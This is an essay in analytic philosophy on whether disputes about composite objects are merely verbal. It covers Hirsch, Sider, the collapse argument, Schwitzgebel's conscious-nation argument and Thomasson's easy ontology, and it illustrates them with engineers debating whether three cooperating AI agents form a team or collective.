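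Nihilists can reply that gunk is impossible. But then the two sides disagree about which situations are possible, so they can't use "true in the same possible situations" as common ground. Hawthorne complains more generally that people who call ontological disputes verbal often overlook how rival ontologies differ over what is possible. Hirsch limits his claim that the dispute is verbal to cases where both sides agree that there are partless things, and he suspects that whether there are any is a real question. The engineers can ignore gunk as long as they agree about what the agents ultimately consist of.

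### Disputes that are not verbal

Most disputes fail Hirsch's test. He says that for almost any question outside philosophy, such as whether God exists or whether there is life on other planets, we have no idea how to interpret both sides as speaking truly.

Some philosophical disputes also fail Hirsch's test for being verbal. Carnap thought that the question whether there are numbers came down to a choice of language, but Hirsch doubts it. People who believe in sets (platonists) can make elaborate claims about infinite sets of sets of persons, claims that are true in some possible situations and false in others. People who reject sets (nominalists) don't seem to have any sentences to pair with these. Platonists can translate what nominalists say, but nominalists apparently can't translate what platonists say, and Hirsch requires each side to be able to translate the other. He admits that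 a clever enough use of plurals and other devices might supply the missing sentences. His result about tables depends on agreement about sets, since a nihilist may need sets to translate the universalist.

Hirsch also exempts the dispute over dualism, the view that the mind is something more than the body and what it does. Those who identify mental states with physical states, or with the roles those states play, can't say even roughly in which situations the dualist's claims would be true. If the engineers disagreed about whether the team had experiences of its own, that dispute would probably not be verbal either, even if their dispute over whether the team exists is verbal.

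Ethics is another exception. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece, Hirsch discusses Peter Singer, who holds that people must give up far more for strangers than most people think. Hirsch doesn't think a survey of English usage could answer Singer, because Singer and his critics disagree in their attitudes, not only in how they use "morally required". Eklund wonders whether Hirsch can keep his argument out of ethics without relying on this account of moral words.

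### Ordinary English and the word "collective"

If several languages are possible, Hirsch thinks it is easy to tell which one English speakers use. They use the one in which what they ordinarily say about tables is true. He can hardly imagine a philosopher who grants that people in North America might have spoken such a language but insists that they actually speak one in which they are wrong about tables. He concludes that in plain English there are tables and no table-Moon, and that a universalist or nihilist who claims to be speaking plain English is mistaken about what its words mean.

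Ordinary speakers sometimes accept principles that conflict with what they say about ordinary things. Many would agree that two things can't be in the same place at the same time, and that a car survives a change of tyre. But after the change the car is made of different matter, so the car and its matter seem to be two things in one place. Hirsch thinks an interpreter should treat the principle as false, because it is more charitable to suppose that people are wrong about one tricky generalisation than about all their countless everyday reports about cars. Many philosophers talk differently, but this matters little because they also disagree with one another.

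Quantifier variance also gives restrictivists an answer to Lewis's argument from vagueness, which relies on the premise that "there is" can't be vague. If "there is" could have any of several meanings, English speakers may never have settled on exactly one, and the phrase can then be vague in the same harmless way as "tall". Hirsch and Warren use this to explain how it can be unclear whether something exists. For example, when the messages between some agents dwindle to one a year, it may be unclear whether there is still a team, and we can say so without believing in a team that half exists.

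English usage may not settle as much as Hirsch hopes. McGrath imagines a language whose "there is" leaves out planets. Its speakers say "There are no planets", which is true in their language, but he thinks someone who says "There are planets" still does better, because that person says something they can't. The language without planets would not become the better one just because most people spoke it. *Trees and Tables versus Crackpot Ontology* (Kitsik 2012) suggests that ontologists may be proposing a change in how people think, to make people's beliefs fit together better, rather than trying to speak plain English. Hirsch could accept this as a proposal, but it would not show that anyone had been wrong about tables.

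English usage about groups mostly favours the second engineer. People ordinarily say "There is a swarm of bees in the chimney" to report what they see, and by Hirsch's standards the sentence is true when the bees are there. "Team" is just as familiar. Someone who accepted that three agents had divided up a job and corrected one another's work, but denied that there was a team, would sound as odd as someone who denied that there was a table.

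"Swarm" and "collective" are less settled when people use them of AI agents, partly because it is unclear which things the nouns apply to, as when people ask whether a glass is a cup. Suppose a company reports that a swarm attacked its server, then learns that the requests came from two hundred agents that belonged to different people and never interacted. If most speakers would withdraw the word, interaction is part of what makes "There was a swarm" true, but if they would keep it, "swarm" just means a lot of agents. Hirsch's idea of interpreting people charitably, by what they would take back, gives a way to find out, but only once speakers have such dispositions and mostly share them.

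It may also be unclear whether speakers are counting a swarm as something in addition to its agents. "The swarm was busy last night" may just be a short way of saying that the agents were busy. This reading would be less plausible if people began to count swarms and to say that last week's swarm was back with new members, because they would then be using "swarm" much as they use "team".

Researchers might fix a technical meaning, as biologists did for "fish", but other people need not follow them. The narrator of *Moby-Dick* knows how whales differ from other sea creatures but still calls them fish. Hirsch thinks "Whales are fish" would be strictly true in a community where everyone talked this way. Similarly, a laboratory might reserve "collective" for agents with a shared plan while a newspaper uses it for any crowd of agents, and both could be right about the same job. Where English speakers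 as a whole are still divided, charity doesn't favour either usage, and anyone who insists that forty loosely connected agents are or aren't a collective is recommending a way to use the word.

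## Sider's proposed language for ontology and other replies to Hirsch

Even if Hirsch is right that universalists and nihilists speak different languages, they could agree to speak the same one from now on. Sider proposes a language he calls Ontologese, which is English except that "there is" has whatever meaning best fits the structure of reality. If exactly one meaning fits best, then in Ontologese it is either true or false that the planner, the coder and the checker make up a fourth thing, and an engineer who gives the wrong answer is mistaken about more than words.

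### Words that fit and words that don't

The idea of fit is easiest to grasp with descriptive words. Sider borrows an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is grue if it is green before a certain future date or blue from that date on, and bleen if it is blue before the date or green from then on. People could describe all green and blue things in these words without saying anything false, but they would have to say that a lawn that stays green changes from grue to bleen on that date. Sider thinks that they would still understand the world badly, because green things are alike in a way that grue things are not. He makes the same point about a word that applies to electrons, buildings, dinner jackets and dogs.

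The engineers could similarly define "plecker" to apply to checkers until Friday and to planners afterwards. A report about pleckers might contain no false sentences, but "Pleckers catch errors" would stop being true on Friday even though no agent had changed what it does.

Sider thinks that scientists already rely on this idea. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of physics, argued that whether we call spacetime flat or curved is a matter of convention, because a physicist can describe it as flat by positing forces that distort every measuring rod. Sider replies that there is a fact about whether spacetime is flat or curved, but only if some ways of describing distances fit reality better than others.

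He then applies the idea to "there is", comparing "Something is human" with "Something is located in North America". If "something" fits the structure of reality, the two facts are really alike, since in each case something is a certain way. Quantifier variantists hold that the repeated word is no more a sign of real similarity than a repeated "grue" would be.

A meaning for "there is" can obey the usual logical rules and still be unsuitable for describing the world. Sider imagines a man who is perfectly logical, has an opinion about everything, and is mad. Among other things, he believes that robots are stealing his luggage. Suppose that in some language every sentence S means "according to this man, S". In that language, "There is a robot that steals luggage" is true, and "there is" obeys the usual rules because the man accepts whatever follows from his beliefs. Nobody would want to describe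 the world in this language. Hirsch can reject it without appealing to structure, because it is not equivalent to English, since its sentences only report what the man believes. Sider needs the further claim that even among *equivalent* languages, one meaning of "there is" is better than the rest.

That claim does not favour any side in the dispute about composition. Sider points out that there might be gerrymandered objects, such as the sum of the coder and the Eiffel Tower, in the best sense of "there is". Such an object is unnatural in its features rather than in its existence.

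### The argument from our best theories

Quine advised people to believe in the things that must exist for their best theory to be true. Sider adds that they should assume the theory's basic vocabulary fits the structure of reality. Every serious theory anyone has proposed, in physics, mathematics, social science or everyday life, uses "there is" or something equivalent. Sider concludes that "there is" probably fits that structure, and that questions in such indispensable vocabulary are real questions. He calls the argument "by no means conclusive".

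The success of physics supports less than Sider needs. Every theory uses some "there is", but physicists would use one whether they spoke the nihilist's language or the universalist's. Sider replies in a footnote that the success of particle physics suggests that "electron" has a single natural meaning, unlike "jade", which covers more than one kind of stone. He thinks the success of quantifiers suggests the same about each of them. But chemists can tell the kinds of jade apart by testing them. Nobody has a test that separates the nihilist's "there is" from the universalist's, so the success of physics seems to support both equally.

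Sider is more convincing when he argues that his opponents cannot avoid metaphysics. Everyone has to decide which differences between theories are real. Stating physics in feet rather than metres makes no real difference, but most people think that flat and curved spacetime are real alternatives. Someone who says that no meaning of "there is" is best also makes a claim about how much structure the world has, and no experiment or dictionary supports that claim either. Sider calls quantifier variance "just more metaphysics". He later described it more kindly as a metaphysical view that, if true, makes some further metaphysical questions disappear.

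If Sider is right, the engineers' question about a fourth thing has an answer that does not depend on how anyone talks. They would have to look for it by comparing theories for simplicity and similar virtues. Sider's own nihilism gives one such answer, that in Ontologese there would be no team and no coder. In *The new collapse argument against quantifier variance* (2023), he holds nihilism only for the best sense of "there is", and only if there are no sets, though he is now tentatively inclined to believe in sets and to explain parts in terms of them.

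Yet Sider agrees with Hirsch that we would misinterpret ordinary speakers if we counted "There are chairs" as false. He thinks they use "there is" in a wider sense than his own. To show how freely English speakers introduce objects, he gives the example of a parent telling a child that an agreement is what people make when they agree. By the same standard, the second engineer can truly say in English that there is a team. Sider and Hirsch therefore disagree less about what the engineers should say at work than about whether a better question remains after they have said it.

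### Hirsch's reply

Sider has two accounts of how philosophers could come to use "there is" with the best meaning. The first comes from Lewis, who held that words tend to stand for whatever fits reality best among the candidates that roughly match their use. If this tendency is strong enough, "there is" in English already has the best meaning. If it is too weak, Sider's second account is that philosophers could start speaking Ontologese. They would keep the logical rules for "there is", let no disputed sentence such as "There are tables" count towards its meaning, drop all tacit restrictions, and intend to speak as fundamentally as possible.

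Hirsch objected in 2008 that nobody can change languages in this way. In *Hirsch's Attack on Ontologese*, Sider (2014) quotes Hirsch's example of someone who moves to Israel and announces that they intend to speak the world's oldest language. If what they say sounds exactly like Hebrew, they are speaking Hebrew rather than bad Sumerian. Likewise, if two philosophers promise to speak the best language, and one then talks like van Inwagen and the other like an ordinary English speaker, it is more plausible that they still speak different languages. Hirsch also does not think that speakers can decide which of their sentences an interpreter should treat charitably. A religious community could not make its prayers more likely to be true by stipulating that they deserve extra charity. Hirsch advises ontologists to argue in their present languages about which sentences are true in the best one.

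Sider replies that a speaker of Ontologese, unlike the would-be speaker of Sumerian, already knows the grammar and nearly all the vocabulary. The speaker only has to suspend charity for one expression, which Sider thinks scientists also do. He imagines physicists discussing whether simultaneity is transitive, that is, whether two events that are each simultaneous with a third must be simultaneous with each other. Someone points out that the ordinary meaning of "simultaneous" makes the answer yes by definition. The physicists can agree to ignore this, because they want to know about time and not about English.

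Hirsch also argued that English speakers would have to reject the universalist's language as a candidate for the best one. Adapted to the coder and the Eiffel Tower, and leaving out some details about time, his argument runs:

1. Nothing is made up of the coder and the Eiffel Tower. (This is true in English.)
2. There is such a thing if and only if the fact that there is one belongs to the structure of reality.
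3. So that fact does not belong to the structure of reality.
4. "There is such a thing" is true in the universalist's language.
5. If that sentence is true in a language whose "there is" fits reality, then the fact that there is such a thing belongs to the structure of reality.
6. So the "there is" of the universalist's language does not fit reality.

Sider answers that "the fact that there is such a thing" changes meaning within the argument. The phrase may stand for what English speakers would express with those words, or for what speakers of the best language would express with them. If the universalist's language is the best one, line 2 is true only on the English reading and line 5 only on the best-language reading, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

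This seems right, but it doesn't address the worry behind the argument about how philosophers who mean different things by "there is" could mean the same thing by "structure". Sider wants them to treat "structure" as a theoretical term like "charge" in physics, which stands for whatever real feature roughly fits its use, even when its users hold false beliefs about that feature. He adds that this works only if there is such a feature, and calls that "a big if!" Hirsch and Warren see a dilemma. If sentences about what exists "in reality" have clear truth conditions, an interpreter can again find a language for each side in which that side's sentences are true. If they don't, nobody knows what the sides are arguing about.

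Physicists who disagree about charge can run experiments and take back what they said, as Hirsch's friend would about the ball, but two philosophers who have heard every argument about the fourth thing have nothing similar to change their minds. *Sider's Ontologese Introduction Instructions* (2018) raises the related problem that the instructions will fail for people whose present language is too far from Ontologese, as English may be.

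Sider says he is trying only to describe a stable position from which someone could resist Hirsch, not to convert him, and he succeeds. The engineers could consistently believe that their question has a deep answer, although nothing in the invoice job gives them a reason to believe it. In *Is the Hirsch–Sider Dispute Merely Verbal?*, Marsh goes further and argues that Hirsch's dispute with Sider is itself merely verbal by Hirsch's own standards.

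### The collapse argument

Other critics doubt that "there is" can have several meanings in the first place. Their argument goes back to a result that the logician J. H. Harris published in 1982. Put the universalist's and the nihilist's expressions into one language, as "something-U" and "something-N", and let both obey Hirsch and Warren's two rules for "there is". Logicians call the rule that leads from a named thing to "something" the introduction rule, and the rule for drawing conclusions from "something" the elimination rule. Let a team be one thing made up of agents. Then:

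1. Something-U is a team. (The universalist says this about the invoice job.)
2. Trio is a team. (This introduces "Trio" as a name for the thing in line 1.)
3. Something-N is a team. (This follows from line 2 by the introduction rule for "something-N".)
4. So line 3 follows from line 1. (This is the elimination rule for "something-U", since line 3 doesn't mention Trio.)

The same steps with U and N exchanged lead from "Something-N is a team" to "Something-U is a team". Each sentence therefore implies the other, and the same is true if any other word replaces "team", so the two expressions must cover the same things. If the argument works, at least one of the universalist and the nihilist is wrong about whether there is a fourth thing, but it doesn't show which.

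The step from line 2 to line 3 is the doubtful one. "Trio" is a name in the universalist's language, but the nihilist's introduction rule covers only names in the nihilist's language, none of which stands for a team. According to Eklund's *Collapse and the Varieties of Quantifier Variance* (2021), Jared Warren, Hirsch's co-author, pointed out in 2015 that the opening line and the conclusion belong to different languages. Warren's nihilist translates line 2 with a plural, roughly as "The planner, the coder and the checker are working as a team", which does not imply that any one thing is a team.

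Hirsch and Warren compare the mistake to a simpler one. Suppose that speakers of another language call sharks "dogs". Their sentence "Dogs live in the water" is true, but English speakers can't conclude that dogs live in the water. In the same way, a nihilist can admit that "Trio is a team" is true in the universalist's language without admitting that Trio is a team. Hirsch and Warren think the collapse argument is valid within a single language, where it doesn't threaten quantifier variance, but fallacious when applied across languages.

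Critics can ask why the two expressions shouldn't share a language. Warren answers that adding the universalist's rules to the nihilist's language would change that language, so a collapse in the combined language shows nothing about the original. Eklund finds this a little hasty, because if two meanings are both possible, we would naturally expect that one language could have a word for each. A variantist could also weaken the introduction rule so that line 3 needs an extra premise, "Something-N is Trio", which the nihilist denies. The philosopher Jason Turner uses a rule of this kind to defend the view that there are several ways of being, each with its own range of things. Eklund thinks the rule suits Turner's view better than Hirsch's, since the nihilist's "something" is supposed to be unrestricted.

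Eklund's main contribution is to ask how much a variantist needs to defend. If the nihilist uses plurals to interpret the universalist, the nihilist has found a language that has the same words but works differently, not a second "there is" that covers more things. Eklund makes a similar point about Hirsch and Warren's use of sets to explain the universalist's language word by word. If "Trio" stands for a set that the nihilist already believes in, the universalist no longer seems to believe in anything extra.

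This would matter to someone who holds that "there is" has many genuine meanings, all equally good. Eklund used to think that this view best captured the significance of quantifier variance. He now leans towards the view that a language with our idea of existence is one of many that describe the world equally well, and that the others may have nothing that counts as "there is". On that view it doesn't matter whether the nihilist and the universalist use the same kind of expression, so the collapse argument loses most of its interest. The engineers' reports could be equally good descriptions of the invoice job even if only one of them contained a real "there is".

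### Dorr's version, and Sider's second thoughts

Cian Dorr has a version of the argument that avoids names. In the 2023 paper, Sider calls the original argument "a hot mess" and thinks Dorr's is better, though Dorr does not regard his version as decisive.

Dorr's argument is about meanings instead of words. Take the meaning of "something-U" to be a function U that turns a concept into a proposition, so that U(team) is what the universalist says with "Something is a team". N(team) is what the nihilist says with the same words. The two rules become claims about what guarantees what:

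- Introduction: being a team guarantees that N(team) is true.
- Elimination: whatever being a team guarantees, U(team) also guarantees.

So U(team) guarantees N(team). Exchanging U and N gives the converse, so the two meanings are again equivalent. Confining "Trio" to its own language does not block this argument, because the argument uses no names.

Sider nevertheless thinks that a variantist can answer. His example concerns van Inwagen's organicist and chairs, but the answer also applies to the nihilist and teams. Nihilists are prepared to infer "Something is a team" from any sentence of the form "a is a team". No sentence of that form is true in their language, so their habits of reasoning never commit them to the conclusion. Dorr's introduction rule is stronger than these habits support, because it requires that being a team guarantee the truth of N(team). A variantist can deny this,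 since agents can be arranged team-wise while "Something is a team" remains false in the nihilist's language.

If the nihilist's "something" doesn't fully obey Dorr's rules, it seems that only one "something" does, the one in the largest possible language, which counts every sum of things and every stage in a thing's history as an object. That would be a problem for quantifier variance, which was supposed to treat the languages as equals. Sider replies that the largest language's "something" is special only because it is sensitive to every difference in how particles are arranged, and that this has nothing to do with whether its objects really exist.

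Sider himself needs the defence he gives Hirsch. If "there is" could have only one meaning, he would have to say that English speakers are wrong about chairs after all. On his present view, the collapse argument does not stop the two engineers from both speaking truly, provided they really speak different languages.

### Could it be a matter of wording whether a group feels anything?

Hirsch exempts the dispute over dualism from his verdict. But people who reject dualism can also disagree about whether a group has experiences, and it is less clear what he should say about that disagreement.

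In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2015) starts from what materialists, who think minds are entirely physical, usually accept. They think rabbits are conscious, and they would say the same of aliens who behaved much as we do, even if their bodies worked quite differently, since refusing would be prejudice in favour of life on Earth. Schwitzgebel argues that they should then accept that a being whose parts are spread out in space can be conscious, and that someone who accepts this and thinks rabbits are conscious has little ground for excluding the United States.

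Schwitzgebel thinks of the United States as a concrete thing with people among its parts. According to *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016), the country monitors itself, reports on its own condition, processes information in complex ways and pursues goals, and so meets every plausible materialist standard for consciousness. He does not insist on this conclusion, and when he announced the argument in *New Paper in Draft* (2012), he left four responses open: accept that the country is conscious, give up materialism, look for a good reason to accept materialism without the conclusion, or become sceptical of this style of metaphysics.

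In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Kammerer (2015) tries the third response and offers a principle to exclude such groups. Schwitzgebel objects that the principle may not exclude all actual groups of people, that it seems ad hoc, and that it makes a group's consciousness depend oddly on the internal organisation of its members.

The argument starts from a claim in the 2012 draft of the paper, where Schwitzgebel says that there seems to be no principled reason to deny that a scattered but informationally integrated being is an entity. A nihilist would deny that it is one, but the question about experience would remain. Nihilists also deny that there are human bodies, and they still have to account for toothache. If they say that some particles arranged person-wise jointly feel pain, we can ask whether 300 million people arranged nation-wise jointly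 feel anything.

So "Is there a subject here that feels something?" contains two questions, whether there is one thing here and whether it feels anything. Hirsch may be right that the first is a matter of wording, but it would not follow that the second is too.

A deflationist can try to show that it is. Two materialists might agree about every person, message and law in the United States but disagree about what it takes to feel something. One says that anything feels if it monitors itself, processes information in complex ways and pursues goals. The other says that it must also have a single continuous body. Each can work out when the other's sentences are true. The second can translate the first's "The country feels something" as "The country monitors itself, processes information in complex ways and pursues goals". By Hirsch's test their dispute is verbal, like the one about whether a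 glass is a cup.

Someone might protest that there is still a fact about whether the country *really* feels anything, but the deflationist will ask what that fact could be. As Sider describes it, many people are led to quantifier variance by the thought that once the arrangement of the particles is fixed, all the facts are fixed, and we only have to settle how our sentences match up with them. A materialist who accepts this about tables needs a reason not to accept it about feelings. A dualist has a reason, since dualists think there is more to the world than the arrangement of the particles, but then the dispute is about dualism, and Hirsch already counts that dispute as real.

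But the materialist does have a reason, which comes from the discussion of "grue". Even if the particles fix everything, "feels something" may stand for a natural property, as "electron" does. According to Sider, Hirsch accepts that some *predicates* fit reality better than others and objects only when Sider says the same of "there is". If there is a real likeness between a person in pain and a rabbit in pain, then the United States either shares it or doesn't, and at least one of the two materialists has the wrong standard. They might discover this and take back what they said, as people did after calling fool's gold "gold".

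The deflationary answer therefore works only if consciousness has no such nature and "feels" is a loose word like "cup". That is hard to believe about one's own case, since someone with a burnt hand can know that it hurts without knowing how other people use "pain". Perhaps "feels" clearly applies to people and rabbits, and whether it applies to countries is unsettled, but a materialist would have to argue for this. Quantifier variance doesn't help, because it is a view about "there is".

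The engineers may therefore count the three invoice agents and their team as three things or four, as they like, but they can't learn from the count whether the team feels anything. The team probably feels nothing, because three agents that sort invoices have very little of the organisation that Schwitzgebel finds in the United States, and a group might have goals without feelings. If the team did feel something, the first engineer could still avoid the word "team" by saying that the planner, the coder and the checker jointly have a feeling that none of them has alone. That would be just as surprising, and the engineers could not learn it by deciding how to use "there is".

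## The new committee: Thomasson's easy argument that groups exist

Thomasson thinks the engineers can find out whether there is a team without comparing languages or looking for the best meaning of "there is". Her model is a department meeting where someone nominates three people to be the new climate committee, and they accept. From then on the department has a climate committee, and anyone who says it doesn't is wrong.

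Some philosophers find this suspicious. Nikk Effingham considers churchgoers who create a football team by agreeing aloud to have one, and objects that only wizards can bring things into existence by saying a few phrases. Thomasson replies with what she calls the worst magic trick in the world. A magician puts a left glove and a right glove into a hat, says "Shazam!" and takes out a pair of gloves. Nobody gasps, because a left glove and a right glove are all it takes for there to be a pair. In the same way, the nomination and the acceptances are all it takes for there to be a committee.

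The words spoken at the meeting create a committee only if the speaker has the authority to appoint one. A stranger who nominated the same three people would not have created a committee. Other groups take more than words to create. Thomasson mentions some that need a vote or a constitutional amendment, and others that need years of living, working and struggling together.

### The rule behind the argument

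A term's application conditions are the rules of use that fix when it applies to something. Thomasson holds that Ks exist if and only if the facts meet the application conditions of "K", where "K" is any general term, such as "committee" or "table". In *Existence questions* (2008), Thomasson reaches this rule in two steps. Committees exist if and only if the word "committee", with its present meaning, refers to something, and the word refers to something if and only if the facts meet its application conditions.

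She compares application conditions to rules of grammar, which people can follow without being able to state. Children learn "dog" because adults use the word in some situations but not in others, and correct children's mistakes. The conditions for legal and institutional words are easier to state, because people introduced many of these words by stating their conditions. For example, if the legislature votes for a bill and the president signs it, there is a law.

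To find out whether Ks exist, we work out what the term "K" requires and then check whether the world meets those requirements. For example, "witch" was supposed to apply to women with supernatural powers from a pact with the devil. No woman has such powers, so there are no witches.

An easy argument puts the two steps together. It starts from something that nobody in the dispute denies and adds a conceptual truth, which people can recognise just by understanding the words. (Quine would object to the idea of a conceptual truth.) One of Thomasson's examples starts from two cups on a table. If there are two cups, then the number of cups is two, so there is a number. The argument for the committee has the same form:

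1. Uncontroversial truth: someone with the authority to appoint a committee nominated three people to it, and they accepted.
2. Conceptual truth: if someone with that authority nominates people to a committee and they accept, there is a committee.
3. Conclusion: there is a committee.

The argument is often unnecessary. Someone who understands "table" can look inside a restaurant and see that there are tables, and a department secretary can check the minutes to see that the committee exists.

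Many philosophers have proposed a single test that anything must pass to exist, such as not depending on minds. Committees would fail that test, since there would be none if nobody had ever thought or spoken. Thomasson replies that independence from minds may be a fair requirement for mountains but was never a condition for applying the word "committee". She thinks philosophers who propose such tests wrongly apply a condition for one kind of term to all terms.

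Like Hirsch, Thomasson denies that inventing a term brings anything into existence. Hawley (2016), in *Comments on Ontology Made Easy by Amie Thomasson*, counts this among the strengths of Thomasson's view. The point is easy to miss with committees because people do create them by talking, but the nomination creates the climate committee, not the invention of the word "committee".

### What someone saves by denying the committee

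Effingham also objects that groups would add too much to our ontology, the list of things we take to exist. Thomasson allows that positing fewer things may matter when scientists choose between explanations. An astronomer who posits an unseen planet to explain a wobble in another planet's orbit takes a risk, because there may be no such planet. But someone who grants the meeting, the nomination and the acceptances has already granted everything that "committee" requires. If they then refuse to say that there is a committee, they avoid the word without believing in any less.

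The reply works only for people who accept the conceptual truth in the second premise. Sider, who once defended nihilism because it does without the notion of a part, could say that the nomination leaves open whether there is a further thing, and that a theory without one really is more economical. So economy doesn't settle the dispute, because accepting the committee makes a theory less economical only if the premise is false.

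Things whose existence can be established by an easy argument also explain very little. Hawley discusses Thomasson's use of a joke from Molière, in which a doctor explains that poppies make people sleepy because they have a "dormitive virtue", which is only a grander way of saying that they make people sleepy. Similarly, "They caught the error because they were a team" explains nothing if being a team just consists in catching one another's errors. Hawley is not sure that the point carries over to complicated social things, since it is less clear that two people's being married is the very same fact as their having gone through a ceremony. But an engineer who learns that there is a team only through an easy argument has no new reason to expect anything from the agents.

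### "Is there some object that they make up?"

A nihilist may grant that three people accepted a nomination but insist that there is a committee only if those people also make up some object. Thomasson asks what "object" means here and distinguishes three uses.

- "Object" may mean something that holds together and moves around as a unit, like a stone or a cat. A committee is not an object in this sense, since its members go home separately. Nor is a pair of gloves, but there are still pairs of gloves.
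- "Object" may be a covering term, which applies whenever some more specific term does. In this sense there is an object because there is a committee. Nobody can first establish that there is no object and then conclude that there is no committee.
- "Object" may have no application conditions at all. In that case nothing fixes what would make "There is an object" true, and the question has no answer. In *What Do Easy Inferences Get Us?*, Thomasson gives the example "Are there hruglaes?", which nobody can answer because "hruglae" has no meaning.

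So if the engineers ask whether the three agents make up some object, and "object" has no conditions of its own, Thomasson thinks they have not asked anything definite. If they ask whether there is a team, they can answer by working out what "team" requires and reading the log.

Her opponents can try to make the object's existence one of the conditions for applying the specific term. Symonds (2023), in *Thomasson's defence of easy arguments*, gives the example of a condition for marriage that the couple must say the vows and "in so doing, they constitute a new (social) object". Symonds is inclined to agree with Jonathan Schaffer and Daniel Korman that "object" also has a legitimate use that applies to absolutely anything. People seem to understand "There is something in the cellar" before they have any idea what it is. Thomasson can treat this as the covering use, since the sentence is true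 if there is a rat in the cellar, or a puddle. The nihilist will say it is an open question whether there is anything, in the same broad sense, at the meeting besides the three people.

Thomasson has the better case about the English word "committee". The secretary who reads the minutes does not then check for a social object, and nobody thinks this careless. Thomasson's claim that the nihilist's question has no answer is harder to defend. Hawley imagines concrete things with no connection to us in space or time. Neither observation nor thinking about words could tell us whether there are any, but the question seems to make sense. In a review of Thomasson's book *Ontology Made Easy* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Eklund uses this example against her claim that every well-formed question about existence has an answer we can find. Thomasson could reply that we at least know what such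 isolated things would be like. The nihilist, by contrast, can't describe any other difference between a department whose three nominees make up an object and one whose nominees do not.

### From "team" to "swarm"

The matching argument for the invoice job is:

1. The planner, the coder and the checker took different parts of one job, exchanged messages about it and fixed the errors they found.
2. If several agents do this, there is a team.
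3. There is a team.

Both engineers accept the first premise, because they have read the log. If the first engineer still rejects the conclusion, they must think "team" requires something more. That is reasonable, since many people would hesitate to call strangers who cooperate to push a stalled car off the road a team. Katherine Ritchie, whose account Thomasson discusses, classes teams with clubs and courts, as organised groups whose members share intentions and are free to choose whether to belong. The three agents did not choose to belong, because the shop owner started them. But people also use "team" for groups whose members had no choice, as when farmers speak of a team of horses.

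The engineers are now arguing about how strict the conditions for applying a word are and about what the agents did, and they can make progress on both questions. The answer depends on the term and its conditions, as some possible examples show.

| Term | What it might require | Does the invoice job have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Agents with different roles work together on one job | Yes |
| Team | The same, and each agent chose to join | No |
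| Collective | Messages link agents that work on the same job (the engineers' own rule) | Yes |
| Swarm | There are a large number of agents | No, there are only three |
| Swarm | Many agents respond to one another and none directs the rest | No, there are only three, and the planner hands out the work |

English speakers have not settled which of the two conditions "swarm" has when they use the word for AI agents, and Thomasson does not think a hidden fact makes one of them right. She compares this to asking how many words an editor can change before a novel becomes a different work. If the rules of use don't settle the question, there is nothing more to discover, and people can only decide how to use the term. On this view, as Flocke and Ritchie (2022) describe it, ontologists can work out what a concept means or how people should use it, but they have no substantive metaphysical inquiry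 left to conduct.

People don't always have to decide between the two conditions. If two hundred agents trade results and none of them is in charge, there is a swarm under either one.

"Social group" shows how unsettled a general term can be. Effingham's account of social groups implies that he and Genghis Khan belong to the same group. Margaret Gilbert's account requires members to commit themselves to a shared goal, and it leaves out families. Thomasson suggests that "social group" is a term of art that ordinary speakers hardly use, so there may be no settled conditions for a theory to capture. She suggests asking instead what we want the term for. "AI collective" is probably in the same position. "Do AI collectives exist?" may be harder to answer than "Did these three agents work as a team?" only because the rules for using "collective" are less settled.

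An easy argument also leaves open whether this is the same team as before. Thomasson says that terms have further rules, called co-application conditions, for when we may apply a term again to the same thing. The rules for "team" allow a change of members, but they may not yet cover the case where the shop owner runs two copies of all three agents at once.

People can introduce a new term with whatever conditions they find useful, but they can't attach those conditions to a word that already has different ones. Hawley's example is someone who stipulates that there is a witch whenever there is a mysterious old woman. This person could then argue that there are witches, because there are mysterious old women, and that some people therefore have magic powers, because witches do. Someone could make the same mistake by stipulating that agents that exchange enough messages form a "hive mind", then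 concluding that the invoice agents jointly have thoughts because minds do. Thomasson rules this out by requiring that a new term not let anyone derive claims in the old vocabulary that didn't already follow. Whether an easy argument can legitimately show that a group has goals is a separate question.

### Do the conditions go round in a circle?

Application conditions usually mention other things. Those of "committee" mention people, and those of "law" mention a legislature. Miller (2021), in *Easy Ontology, Regress, and Holism*, discusses Brenner's objection that if the conditions for each term mention something that falls under another term, the series either goes on forever or returns to an earlier term. Nobody could learn an endless series, and a circular one would require us to know whether Ks exist in order to find out whether Ks exist. Thomasson herself bans conditions of the form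 "'K' applies if and only if Ks exist".

She answers that some terms are basic and that people learn them from examples, as children learn "dog". Symonds reports Raab's further objection that this answer undermines her reason for believing in application conditions. She introduced them partly because pointing is ambiguous. In one of her examples, someone in a boat tries to name a new species of fish "baubleheads", but there is only seaweed and rubbish below. The word does not come to refer to seaweed, because the speaker meant to name a kind of animal. So a rule about what sort of thing the speaker has in mind must supplement the pointing. If basic terms need such rules too, we must ask again where the rules end, and if they don't, it is unclear why other terms need them.

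Miller answers Brenner by adopting holism, the view that no term has its application conditions independently of all the others. On this view, application conditions are inevitably circular, but the circularity is harmless. Speakers do not have to learn the whole system at once, because they can understand a term well enough to use it and improve their grasp later.

Some circles are harmless. There are buyers if and only if there are sellers, but neither question has to be settled first, because a sale settles both. Miller's reply is convincing when something outside the circle can settle the questions in this way. It is less convincing about Raab's concern, which is how a language first connects to the world. Someone could memorise a dictionary in an unknown language, see how its words are connected, and still not know which one applies to dogs. Miller allows that pointing can help speakers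 find a term's place in the system, but then Raab can ask again how pointing works.

Neither objection gives the first engineer a reason to accept the agents and reject the team. The conditions for "team" mention agents, jobs and messages, none of which requires teams to exist already. If the conditions for "agent" are circular, that is a problem for agents, which both engineers believe in. "Team" may inherit some unclarity from "agent", but that unclarity would be a problem for both words.

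A nihilist who doubts that there are any agents can reject the first premise. Thomasson would answer with an argument that starts from particles instead. Nihilists mean "arranged table-wise" to cover the shape, the function, the makers' intentions and everything else that ordinary talk of tables requires, except the table itself. Thomasson thinks that anyone who has mastered both ways of speaking may infer from particles arranged table-wise that there is a table, and she could say the same about particles arranged as a coder. But this argument, unlike the step from three agents to a team, needs conditions for applying very basic terms, and the circularity objection is most serious for those terms.

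### Are the conditions ever enough?

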